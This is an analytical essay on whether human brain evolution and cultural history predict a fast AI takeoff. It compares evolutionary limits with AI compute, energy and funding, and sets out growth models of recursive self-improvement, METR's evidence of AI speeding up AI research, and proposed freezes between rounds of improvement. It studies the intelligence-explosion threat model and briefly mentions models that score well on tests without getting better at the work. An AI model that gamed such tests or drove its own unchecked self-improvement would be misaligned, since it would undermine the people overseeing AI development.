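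The best reply to Pope is that culture can't be the whole cause of humans' rise. Apes that grow up among people learn more than other apes, but none has learned to do algebra or write a book. Something in the human brain allows people to use the knowledge around them, and we can't tell from Pope's argument how suddenly that ability can appear. He assumes that individual abilities rose smoothly as brains grew, but we can't confirm this from fossils. AI systems train on an enormous amount of recorded human knowledge, so a small improvement in how well they use it could have a large effect.

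Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the change from genetic to cultural evolution, and to give researchers a chance to study weaker versions first.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson places the rise of humans in a longer series. He divides history into periods of roughly steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. His approximate figures are:

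| Growth mode | What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | size of the largest brains | 30 million years |
| Hunter-gatherers | human population | 250,000 years |
| Farming | population and output | 1,000 years |
| Industry | world economic output | 15 years |

Growth accelerated by successive factors of about 120, 250 and 67. If it accelerated again after industry by a factor within that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 forecast by Hanson of a doubling time between a month and a year.

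Hanson is nevertheless the gradualist in his debates with Yudkowsky. He expects many inventors and companies to contribute, as they did in the industrial revolution, so that no single AI system leaves the rest of the world behind. His forecast also began with a different technology, computer emulations of human brains. Yet a world economy that doubles every month would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, unless output had first doubled over a four-year period.

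Three accelerations are a small sample from which to predict a fourth. The measure also changes, from brain size to population and then to economic output. Counting language, writing or the printing press as separate modes would give different factors. Yudkowsky also objects that people in all these periods could not use their gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. AI systems could make the equivalent changes to themselves, so growth might accelerate more than the series suggests.

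The forecast depends on which comparison is used. Alexander describes the debate as "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another. Christiano cites chess programs, computers and ships as examples of gradual improvement, while Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane and the jump from chimpanzees to humans as examples of sudden change. Alexander parodies the method by arguing that AI will be slow because a computer has a hard case, like a turtle. Comparing causes is more informative than comparing outcomes. For humans, that means working out how much of the surge came from brains, how much from culture, and how much from a change in what selection favoured.

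### What follows if each explanation is right

If better brains account for most of the human advantage, a takeoff could be fast. AI developers might find a small change that improves a system's performance in almost every field and then apply it with far more computing power than any brain has. The human case would show that such a change is possible, but not how close AI developers are to finding one. A single example also can't show whether most paths to high intelligence include such a change.

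If Christiano's explanation is right, we should look for abilities that AI developers are not training for but would suddenly benefit from if they did. The human case gives less reason to expect a jump the more closely developers already select for useful work, including AI research itself.

If culture made most of the difference, how much AI could gain in the same way depends on how much AI systems learn and then lose. Current systems already start with much of what humanity has written down, so they can't repeat the human transition from almost no shared knowledge to a great deal. They could still gain from passing on what they work out while in use, but human history doesn't show how much.

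Since farming began, technology has advanced enormously but brains have not grown, and culture is the best-supported explanation for that progress. Culture is a less complete explanation for the millions of years before farming, because an ape can't acquire human culture without a different brain. The rise of humans is therefore weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because its most sudden part had a cause that AI development mostly lacks, and the part that depended on better brains took millions of years.

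## Which limits on brains apply to engineered AI?

Hominin brains evolved in animals that had to find food every day, learn almost everything from scratch in childhood and reproduce at every stage of their evolution. AI developers work under different conditions, so some limits on brains have no real counterpart in AI, others are much looser, and several apply in a different form.

| Limit on brains | In engineered AI | What remains of it |
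|---|---|---|
| Energy income | Much looser | Money, chips and grid connections |
| Physical size | Almost gone | Heat, and traffic between chips |
| Signal speed | Much looser | Chips wait for data from distant chips |
| Lifespan and childhood | Gone once a model exists | A new design usually needs new training |
| Copying of learned skill | Gone between identical systems | Skills are hard to move to a different design |
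| Search without foresight | Looser | Developers still have to test most ideas |
| Every intermediate must survive | Looser | Funding has to last until a design works |

These limits bear on takeoff in different ways. Limits on energy and size helped determine whether a better brain was a net benefit to an animal. Evolution's lack of foresight and its need for viable intermediates made better brains harder to find. Signal speed limited how fast animals could think, childhood slowed learning, and the loss of learned skills slowed the growth of knowledge.

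### Size, speed and childhood

Skulls and birth canals limit the size of a brain, but an AI system can fill a building. A larger system still has more heat to remove, because chips, like brains, turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Epoch AI generally assumes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 per cent to the peak power of the computing equipment.

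Signals travel far faster between chips than within a brain. A signal takes a tenth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of thin axon. In that time, light in an optical fibre covers about 20,000 kilometres. But chips also work much faster than neurons. A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second completes one cycle in the time light takes to travel 10 centimetres along a fibre, so a signal takes 1,000 cycles to reach a chip 100 metres away. Developers therefore divide up the work so that distant chips exchange data less often, much as a large brain relies on processing within local regions.

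Fast components also allow longer chains of steps. In the half second a person takes to recognise a face, a computer has time for hundreds of millions of steps in sequence, but the brain has time for only about 100 because a neuron takes several milliseconds to respond.

The difference in childhood is even larger. Each person takes about two decades to learn what an adult knows, whereas a developer can train a model once and run as many exact copies as the available chips allow. The copies don't age, so AI largely avoids the loss of learning at death, which Pope sees as the bottleneck in animal evolution.

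Developers can also build on what a model has already learned, whereas no animal starts life with its parent's adult brain and improves on it. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then usually through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The article presents this as an example of what reinforcement learning can add.

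Exact copying works only between systems of the same design. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, points out that developers who want to carry knowledge over from one version to the next have to design the part that stores it so that it can be transferred. Otherwise the new version starts from nothing. It can still learn from the old version's output, though this is closer to teaching than to copying.

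### The power of 52 million brains

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 the largest AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, could supply its computing equipment with about 1,037 megawatts, enough to power about 52 million brains. Colossus 2, the next largest, had about 946 megawatts, enough for 47 million. These are estimates of capacity rather than actual use, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. A site may also divide its power among many separate jobs.

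No animal's energy budget ever grew as fast as the power supply of AI data centers. Hominin brains took three million years to triple in size, whereas Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of the New Carlisle site in 2026.

AI needs so much power partly because it uses energy inefficiently. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations on H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Each chip draws about 700 watts and in practice might perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so training would use about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. Training the model therefore takes roughly 14,000 times as much energy as a human brain uses while growing up. Newer chips would reduce the ratio, but it would still be far above one.

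This inefficiency matters less for AI than it would for an animal. The largest data centre has enough power to supply those 50 gigawatt-hours in about two days. A model also has to be trained only once, whereas every child has to learn separately. If more than 14,000 copies of the model each do work that a person would need 20 years of learning to do, the training uses less energy per copy than a person's brain uses in those 20 years.

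The brain also shows that a physical system can be intelligent on 20 watts. If AI developers couldn't get more power, they could still make progress by getting more from each watt, and the brain suggests that they are far from the physical limit. The brain's efficiency doesn't show how hard those improvements would be to find.

### What limits the budget now?

The main drawback of a larger brain for an animal is the energy it uses, but electricity is a small part of an AI company's spending. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, three months of power for New Carlisle's computing equipment at full capacity would cost about $180 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Power for even five sites of that size would cost less than a tenth of that. Power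 is a limit mainly because a grid connection and new generating capacity can take years to arrange.

Developers have begun to work around that limit. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data centre projects announced since early 2021 that would each need over 100 megawatts. The largest would each need several gigawatts and would use their own power stations instead of a grid connection. Some of these projects may never open, however.

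Chips are a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power rises in line with spending, a company growing fourfold a year in a market growing 2.5-fold increases its share by 60 per cent a year. Starting from a tenth of the supply, it would need all of it within five years.

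The leading developers still have room to grow in this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, most of it used outside these companies. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore expand quickly for a few years by taking a larger share. After that, Epoch AI thinks growth at this pace would require an economic transformation. Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to nearly $40 billion a year. If it quadrupled every year, it would pass $10 trillion in four years, about a third of US GDP.

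Growth on that scale would need money from investors who expect large profits, or revenue from AI that already does a large share of the economy's work. So money only loosely limits AI development at present, and how long that lasts depends on how useful AI turns out to be.

### Do investors act like natural selection?

Neither natural selection nor the market rewards intelligence for its own sake. A larger brain spreads only if, on balance, it leads to more offspring. Similarly, an AI company must eventually earn enough to cover its costs, so a model that was brilliant at something nobody wanted to buy would struggle to attract funding.

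An animal can live on its fat for a few weeks or months, but a lineage can't use energy that its descendants will gather. Investors, however, can fund an AI system before it earns anything. They might put $3 billion into a system that earns nothing for three years if they expect it to earn $2 billion in each of the next three. OpenAI continues to operate, although Radar Digital cites stagnant revenue and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash.

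The potential benefit of an improvement is also larger for AI. A better brain helps one animal and perhaps its relatives, whereas a developer can sell the same improvement to millions of customers. An improvement too small to justify a larger brain in a single hominin could easily justify a longer training run. A useful mutation often dies with its carrier, but when an AI company fails, others can still hire its staff and use its published methods.

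Foresight can also make funding less stable. Investors act on expectations, which selection can't do, so they may all withdraw after a few disappointing results even if the technology is still improving. The comparison with selection is therefore reasonable over decades, when AI has to earn more than it costs, but poor over the few years in which a takeoff might happen.

Engineers who are funded in advance also have less need for every intermediate design to work. A partly formed wheel would rarely help an animal, but an engineer can leave an unfinished design on a computer for a year, or change ten parts of a program before testing any of them.

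A weaker version of the requirement applies when developers want to train a design at full size, because someone has to approve the expense. Existing hardware also favours some designs. AI chips specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers, so a design that depends on other operations may run slowly and look worse than it is. Developers may then reject it, even though it would do well on different chips.

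### How much searching did evolution do?

Training recent AI models has taken far less computation than the 10^41 operations Cotra estimates for all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, a thousand trillion times fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion of the disclosure, says this figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models, but a few times more would hardly affect the comparison.

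The two numbers measure different things. The larger one counts everything that nervous systems did, including every worm's search for food. Little of this activity helped to find better brains, because selection depended only on which animals left offspring. The smaller number covers a single model's training and leaves out failed attempts, smaller experiments and researchers' thinking.

AI developers haven't repeated evolution's search and don't need to. Even if a company used 1,000 times as much computation on those experiments as on the final training, the total would be about 10^29 operations, a trillion times less than Cotra's figure. The 20 million H100s in Epoch AI's estimate, each running at a full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would need about 160 billion years to perform 10^41 operations.

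Cotra gave the 10^41 estimate a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast, and it works better as a rough ceiling on the computation needed than as a best guess. Another of her reference points is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, which is about 10^24 operations. This is a closer match for training a model, because both turn an existing design into a capable system. A model trained with 10^26 operations uses 100 times as much computation as a child's brain does while growing up.

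### What AI inherits from people

AI developers could skip evolution's search partly because they began with its results. Language models learn from human writing, and the ideas in it took people thousands of years to work out. A model that learns to predict the next line of an algebra textbook doesn't have to invent algebra. The developers also have evolved brains, and they took the basic idea of a neural network from biology. The gap between 10^41 and 10^26 therefore doesn't show how little computation it would take to create intelligence from nothing.

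Byrnes adds that early humans had difficulty starting a store of shared ideas, because sharing an idea was of little use unless others were listening, and vice versa. AI developers didn't have this problem because people had already written the ideas down.

This inheritance makes the gap weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to find, but it isn't much of a reason to expect a slow takeoff, because developers still have the text and each new model can learn from it again. It is less clear whether the text will help much beyond human ability, the range that matters for takeoff, since it doesn't contain what no human knows. A model could combine ideas from more fields than any one person has mastered, but imitation alone gives it little practice at going further.

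Reinforcement learning is another source of progress, because it lets a model learn from whether its own attempts succeed. Radar Digital compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text after pretraining, but o3, which had more training in reasoning, scored higher on Anthropic's index (149 to 137). Developers tested the models under different conditions, so the exact gap is unreliable, but ability can clearly rise without better imitation of human text. o3 still depends on inheritance, since it learned from human text before it learned from its own attempts.

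Inherited knowledge can even make it harder to improve a model's ability to learn. Byrnes imagines a developer who wants a model to get better at learning and gives it a biology textbook and a quiz. A model that already knows biology can pass without learning anything from the book. This problem didn't arise in human evolution because the human genome is far too small to store what an adult knows. Babies are born knowing very little about the world, so selection could favour those who were good at learning about it.

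### The outer search and the inner learner

Byrnes uses a program that plays Pac-Man to distinguish two processes that people often confuse. The inner algorithm plays the game, using the image on the screen to choose each move. The outer algorithm is the training procedure that adjusts the inner one until it plays well. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one.

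Many people have therefore compared AI training with evolution, and expected an automated search to find a general intelligence in the way that selection found the human brain. Byrnes thinks this comparison puts training in the wrong place. In his alternative, training corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code that people write |
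| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| Adult's thoughts and actions | Behaviour of the trained model |

This table has no row for natural selection because engineers fill that role in AI development. They write the code and can use theory, earlier failures and each other's work to decide what to try next.

Byrnes gives several reasons why engineers are likely to keep that role. People learned to fly by studying birds and the physics of air, not by varying machines at random and keeping the ones that stayed up longest. Automated search is best at producing algorithms that need little computing power to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and a single trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

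A blind search for new ways of learning is impractical if each trial lasts for months. A trial that shows only which of two versions did better yields at most one bit of information. Several years of trials might yield a few dozen bits, enough to tune some settings but not to invent a new way of learning. Evolution could search this way because it tested whole populations at once and had hundreds of millions of years.

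The history of language models mostly fits Byrnes's picture. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one of the most important changes was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer in 2017–2018. The Transformer's advantage grew as models became larger. People designed the Transformer and, in 2022, corrected a mistake in how developers had been setting up its training. Neither change had to spread through a population over thousands of generations.

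Yet engineering AI resembles evolution in an important way, because developers write the code for training but not what the model learns, and they often can't explain how a trained model does something. Most training calculates, for each of billions of parameters, which small change would reduce the current error. This is much more efficient than random mutation because it adjusts every parameter in a useful direction at once. But like natural selection, it favors changes that help immediately, regardless of where they lead later.

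Byrnes also doubted in 2021 that a trained model could keep building new knowledge without further changes to its parameters, but that doubt looks weaker today. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. Such a system can work through a problem that wasn't in its training, though what it works out doesn't automatically become part of the model. Training has therefore produced some of the inner learning that Byrnes expected people would have to design.

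His distinction still weakens any forecast based on the pace of evolution. The number of generations a mutation needs to spread doesn't affect how quickly an engineer can improve a training program. If AI systems do more of the engineers' work, they take over a search that already uses foresight.

### Limits that engineers have and evolution lacked

Foresight lets developers test fewer ideas, but they usually still have to test more than one. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but that researchers still need chips, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works. If AI systems produced 100 times as many ideas and the number of chips stayed the same, most would have to wait to be tested.

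Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, from people or AI systems, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If both increase tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. If only labour increases, progress is about 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labour and about 45 times as fast with 1,000 times the labour.

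In this formula, a shortage of chips slows progress but never stops it, because enough extra labour can always make up for the shortage. Researchers might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. If some ideas work only at full scale, extra labour will eventually stop being enough, and the formula will be too optimistic. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI could improve itself is about whether labour can keep making up for a lack of chips.

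Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor shows how a slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but about 0.6 per cent of neutrons appeared only after a delay. The reaction couldn't grow without them, so it took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if each round of AI progress needs chips from new factories, growth can't be faster than construction, but that limit no longer applies if better software is enough to keep the process going.

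The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team from the nonprofit evaluator spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

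Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power causes some of the acceleration. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates AI's share at less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments use separate computing power.

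METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of experiments is about to halt progress, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

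Unlike natural selection, AI development also requires someone to choose a test of success, and a model can improve on the test without improving at the work. Choosing a test is easy for a mathematical proof or a program that either runs or crashes. It is much harder for a business strategy or a research plan, where the result may take years to appear and may depend largely on luck.

Measures of AI progress give conflicting results. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did in 2022–2025. Tests of what the models can do show no comparable acceleration, and researchers don't agree on why.

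Much of METR's evidence from Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes Claude as at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but far behind them at choosing goals. If that gap persists, people will have to decide which experiments are worth doing, and their judgement will limit the speed of research. The gap may not persist, because developers can train models on records of which past research choices led to useful results. But such records give far slower and less certain feedback than a program that either runs or crashes.

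## Has evolution ever produced anything like recursive self-improvement?

An AI system that helps with AI research changes the process that will produce its successor. Animals would have done something similar if becoming smarter had made intelligence evolve faster. Several feedback loops in biology improve how evolution works, but intelligence plays no part in the oldest and only a limited part in the rest.

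### Evolution can become better at evolving

In an asexual species, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete. No descendant has both unless one of them arises again in the other line. Sexual reproduction can bring them together in one grandchild, although it can also break up good combinations. Sex evolved more than a billion years ago, long before brains.

Evolvability, a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation, can itself evolve. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor, and several later evolved mutation rates around a hundred times higher than the ancestor's. Animals have also evolved a flexible way of building bodies, in which the same genes do different jobs in different places and at different stages of growth. A mutation can therefore enlarge one part of the brain without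 disrupting the rest of the body.

These changes improved the search for better designs, but no animal's intelligence brought them about. A smarter fish's mutations are no more likely to be useful than its neighbours'. The gains are also limited, because most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so raising the mutation rate eventually does more harm than good.

### When learning guides selection

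Learning can speed up evolution by making an incomplete design useful. In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated animals whose brains needed 20 connections set correctly. A single mistake made the brain useless, so selection couldn't favour a brain that was nearly right. Only about one random brain in a million worked. Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some connections open, which each animal set by trial and error during its life. Animals with no wrong connections and only a few open ones soon found the right settings and had more offspring. Correct inborn connections spread within a few dozen generations.

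An animal's ability to learn can speed up evolution, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. But it helps evolution find only designs that learning can already reach, and as more brain connections become inborn, there is less left to learn. The animals end up with a brain that is better at one task but no better at learning, so the next improvement doesn't come any sooner.

### Arms races between brains

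Sexual selection can produce a runaway process. Suppose some female birds prefer males with long tails. Their sons tend to inherit the long tails, and their daughters tend to inherit the preference. As the preference spreads, a long tail attracts more mates, so tails can keep growing until the harm to survival offsets the advantage in mating. If hominins preferred clever partners, brains could have grown in the same way. Competition for food and status could have had a similar effect, because an individual surrounded by clever rivals gains more from being clever.

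Smarter animals could have made intelligence evolve faster by strengthening selection for it in an arms race. But this acceleration soon reaches a limit. Even a mutation that doubled its carriers' number of offspring would need more than 20 generations, or over 500 years in humans, to spread through a population of 10,000. An arms race also doesn't increase the supply of good mutations.

There is little sign that such a race was ever fast, since hominin brains grew very slowly even in their fastest period.

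### Feedback between genes and culture

Culture can change which genes are useful. Most adult mammals can't digest the sugar in milk, but after people began to keep cattle, genetic variants that let adults digest it spread in several populations. Tools and shared food could also have favoured larger brains, by giving clever hominins more to learn and more energy to support a large brain. If so, intelligence helped create the conditions that selected for more intelligence.

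Culture also allowed populations to grow, which increased the supply of mutations. A mutation that appears about once in 5,000 generations among 10,000 people appears about 160 times in every generation among 8 billion. So human intelligence made one part of the evolutionary search, the generation of mutations, hundreds of thousands of times faster. Yet brains haven't grown since people began farming, because a mutation still has to raise fitness and then takes many generations to spread.

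In the strongest loop in human history, which did not depend on genes, more people had more ideas, some of those ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Growth therefore kept accelerating, as it would in an intelligence explosion. But the loop added more inventors without improving their brains, which still took about two decades to mature. Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when people began having fewer children.

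### A clever parent cannot redesign its young

No animal in these loops uses its intelligence to improve its offspring's brain. A chimpanzee that works out how to crack nuts passes on the same genes it would have otherwise, because learning doesn't rewrite the genes in eggs or sperm. It can teach its young or choose a good mate, but it can't examine the design of its own brain and correct a fault.

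Larger brains also tended to make each round of evolution longer, whereas a fast takeoff would need each round of improvement to get shorter as AI improves. A mouse can breed at about two months old. Wild chimpanzees usually have their first young at 13 or 14, and women in hunter-gatherer societies have theirs at about 19. Humans have shorter gaps between births than chimpanzees, but that doesn't reduce the generation time, which depends on how old parents are when their children are born.

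### What happens when ability feeds back into progress

Economists and AI researchers often represent such a loop with one equation:

dA/dt = k · A^r

A is a measure of ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly current ability affects further progress. Doubling A doubles the rate of progress if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

| r | Type of growth | Time for each doubling |
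|---|---|---|
| 0 | a straight line | twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | faster than a line, slower than exponential | 41% longer |
| 1 | exponential | the same |
| 1.5 | faster than exponential | 29% shorter |
| 2 | faster than exponential | half as long |

When r is above 1, doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, ability reaches infinity after 3.4 years when r is 1.5, and after two years when r is 2. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation can still describe growth well for a while, just as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food.

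Natural selection acting at a constant strength would have an r of roughly zero, because a species' intelligence doesn't affect how fast it improves. An arms race or culture could raise r for a time. But inferring r from a short stretch of history is risky. In Weber's disputed figures for hominin skulls, the percentage growth rate of brains rose as brains got larger. Fitting the equation to his two most recent periods gives an r well above 2, which would imply an approaching explosion in brain size, but brains stopped growing and probably shrank.

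To apply the equation to AI research, economists start from a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent β is how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

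Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how much research they can do with a given amount of computing power. Research labour is then L = C · A, where C is the total computing power. Substituting this into Jones's formula gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, r is 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If the values are swapped, r is 0.8 and progress slows. For progress to accelerate, better software has to increase the supply of AI researchers faster than good ideas become scarce.

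Here, A rises because the same chips can run more AI researchers, each as capable as before. Ord regards this version as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote. Suppose each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. The rate of progress is then k · A · log(A), and A grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. With continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases behaves this way.

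### Why the length of a round matters

That range widens greatly once the model includes separate rounds. An AI system has to finish a piece of work before its successor can benefit, just as a parent has to produce young before selection can act on them. Ability is finite after any finite number of rounds, however much each round adds, so the loop can reach an asymptote only by completing infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

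Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

Generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that the total length of all the rounds is finite. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the *n*th round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years and an asymptote is possible. This small change in the exponent matters more than the size of the gains. The slower sequence has no asymptote even if every round multiplies ability by 2^A, while the faster one has an asymptote even if the *n*th round adds just 1/n.

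Suppose each round improves ability by 10 per cent. Since 1.1^12 is about 3.1, ability triples in 12 rounds. The time this takes depends on the rounds:

| Length of each round | Time to triple |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 300 years |
| Six months | 6 years |
| Six months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 3.6 years |
| As above, but never less than three months | 3.9 years |

If each round keeps being 10 per cent shorter than the last, the lengths of all the rounds add up to five years. Ability is about seven times its starting level after 4.5 years, 34 times after 4.9 years and 250 times after 4.99 years. By then, developers would have about ten hours per round to design, train and test a new system.

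Now suppose that no round can be shorter than one month. The first 18 rounds are almost unchanged and take 4.2 years. After that, ability grows exponentially, by 10 per cent a month. At five years it is 13 times its starting level instead of infinite, and at ten years it is about 4,000 times. This is still far faster than any growth in the evolution of brains.

Large gains per round can also make up for long rounds. If ability starts at 2 and squares every six months, it passes 4 billion in two and a half years, even though the rounds never get shorter. A takeoff can therefore be extremely fast without an asymptote. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold acceleration would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

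The minimum length of a round of self-improvement depends on what the AI system is improving. Replacing the machines that print today's computer chips could take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. Repeating only the fastest step is unlikely to achieve much, because the model itself stays the same. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over more research, settle into a faster exponential when rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

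Governments could also set a minimum time between rounds of self-improvement. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes a proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made on 30 November 2026. He wants the US Congress to require a freeze of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, during which the company couldn't use it to develop the next one. A 90-day freeze would allow at most four rounds a year, but it wouldn't limit how much ability grew in each round. Four rounds would increase ability by 46 per cent if each added 10 per cent, or multiply it by 16 if each doubled it.

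### How fast does AI software improve?

Measurements of AI research are more direct evidence about takeoff than animal history is, because they show how much progress a given amount of research produces and whether that changes as AI systems do more of the research. In animals, the equivalent quantities either don't exist or left no trace in fossils, and natural selection usually favoured traits other than intelligence.

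One of the main quantities is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation to match a well-known image-recognition system from 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

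Recent estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then compared models that shared a training method but differed in size to see how much ability comes from extra computation alone, and attributed the rest of the progress to better algorithms. On their central estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, so efficiency doubled every four to five months.

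The estimate is very uncertain. It relies on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and depending on the family, the annual gain could be from nothing to fiftyfold. It also doesn't show that AI was improving itself, because people did nearly all of the research in that period. It measures the progress that AIs doing research would have to speed up.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could reveal an acceleration. In simulations where the rate of progress suddenly doubled, they usually detected the change within two or three months. But they also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations where the rate had not changed. In the real data, ability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, probably because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single advance by human researchers can therefore look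 much like the start of a takeoff.

The choice of scale can mislead too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Ord points out that this measure would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

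### Is the feedback strong enough?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether progress would accelerate once AI systems did all the research, even if developers got no new chips. They asked how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. They call this number r, but it corresponds to λ/β in Jones's formula, not to the exponent 1 + λ − β, so R is a safer name for it. The ratio and the exponent both pass 1 when λ equals β.

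A simple example shows why R matters. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers take three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers take four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes six weeks and each later one is shorter still. In theory, all the doublings would be finished within eight months.

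Earlier analyses by Epoch AI gave Eth and Davidson estimates of R for several kinds of software:

| Type of software | Central estimate of R |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles | 3.5 |

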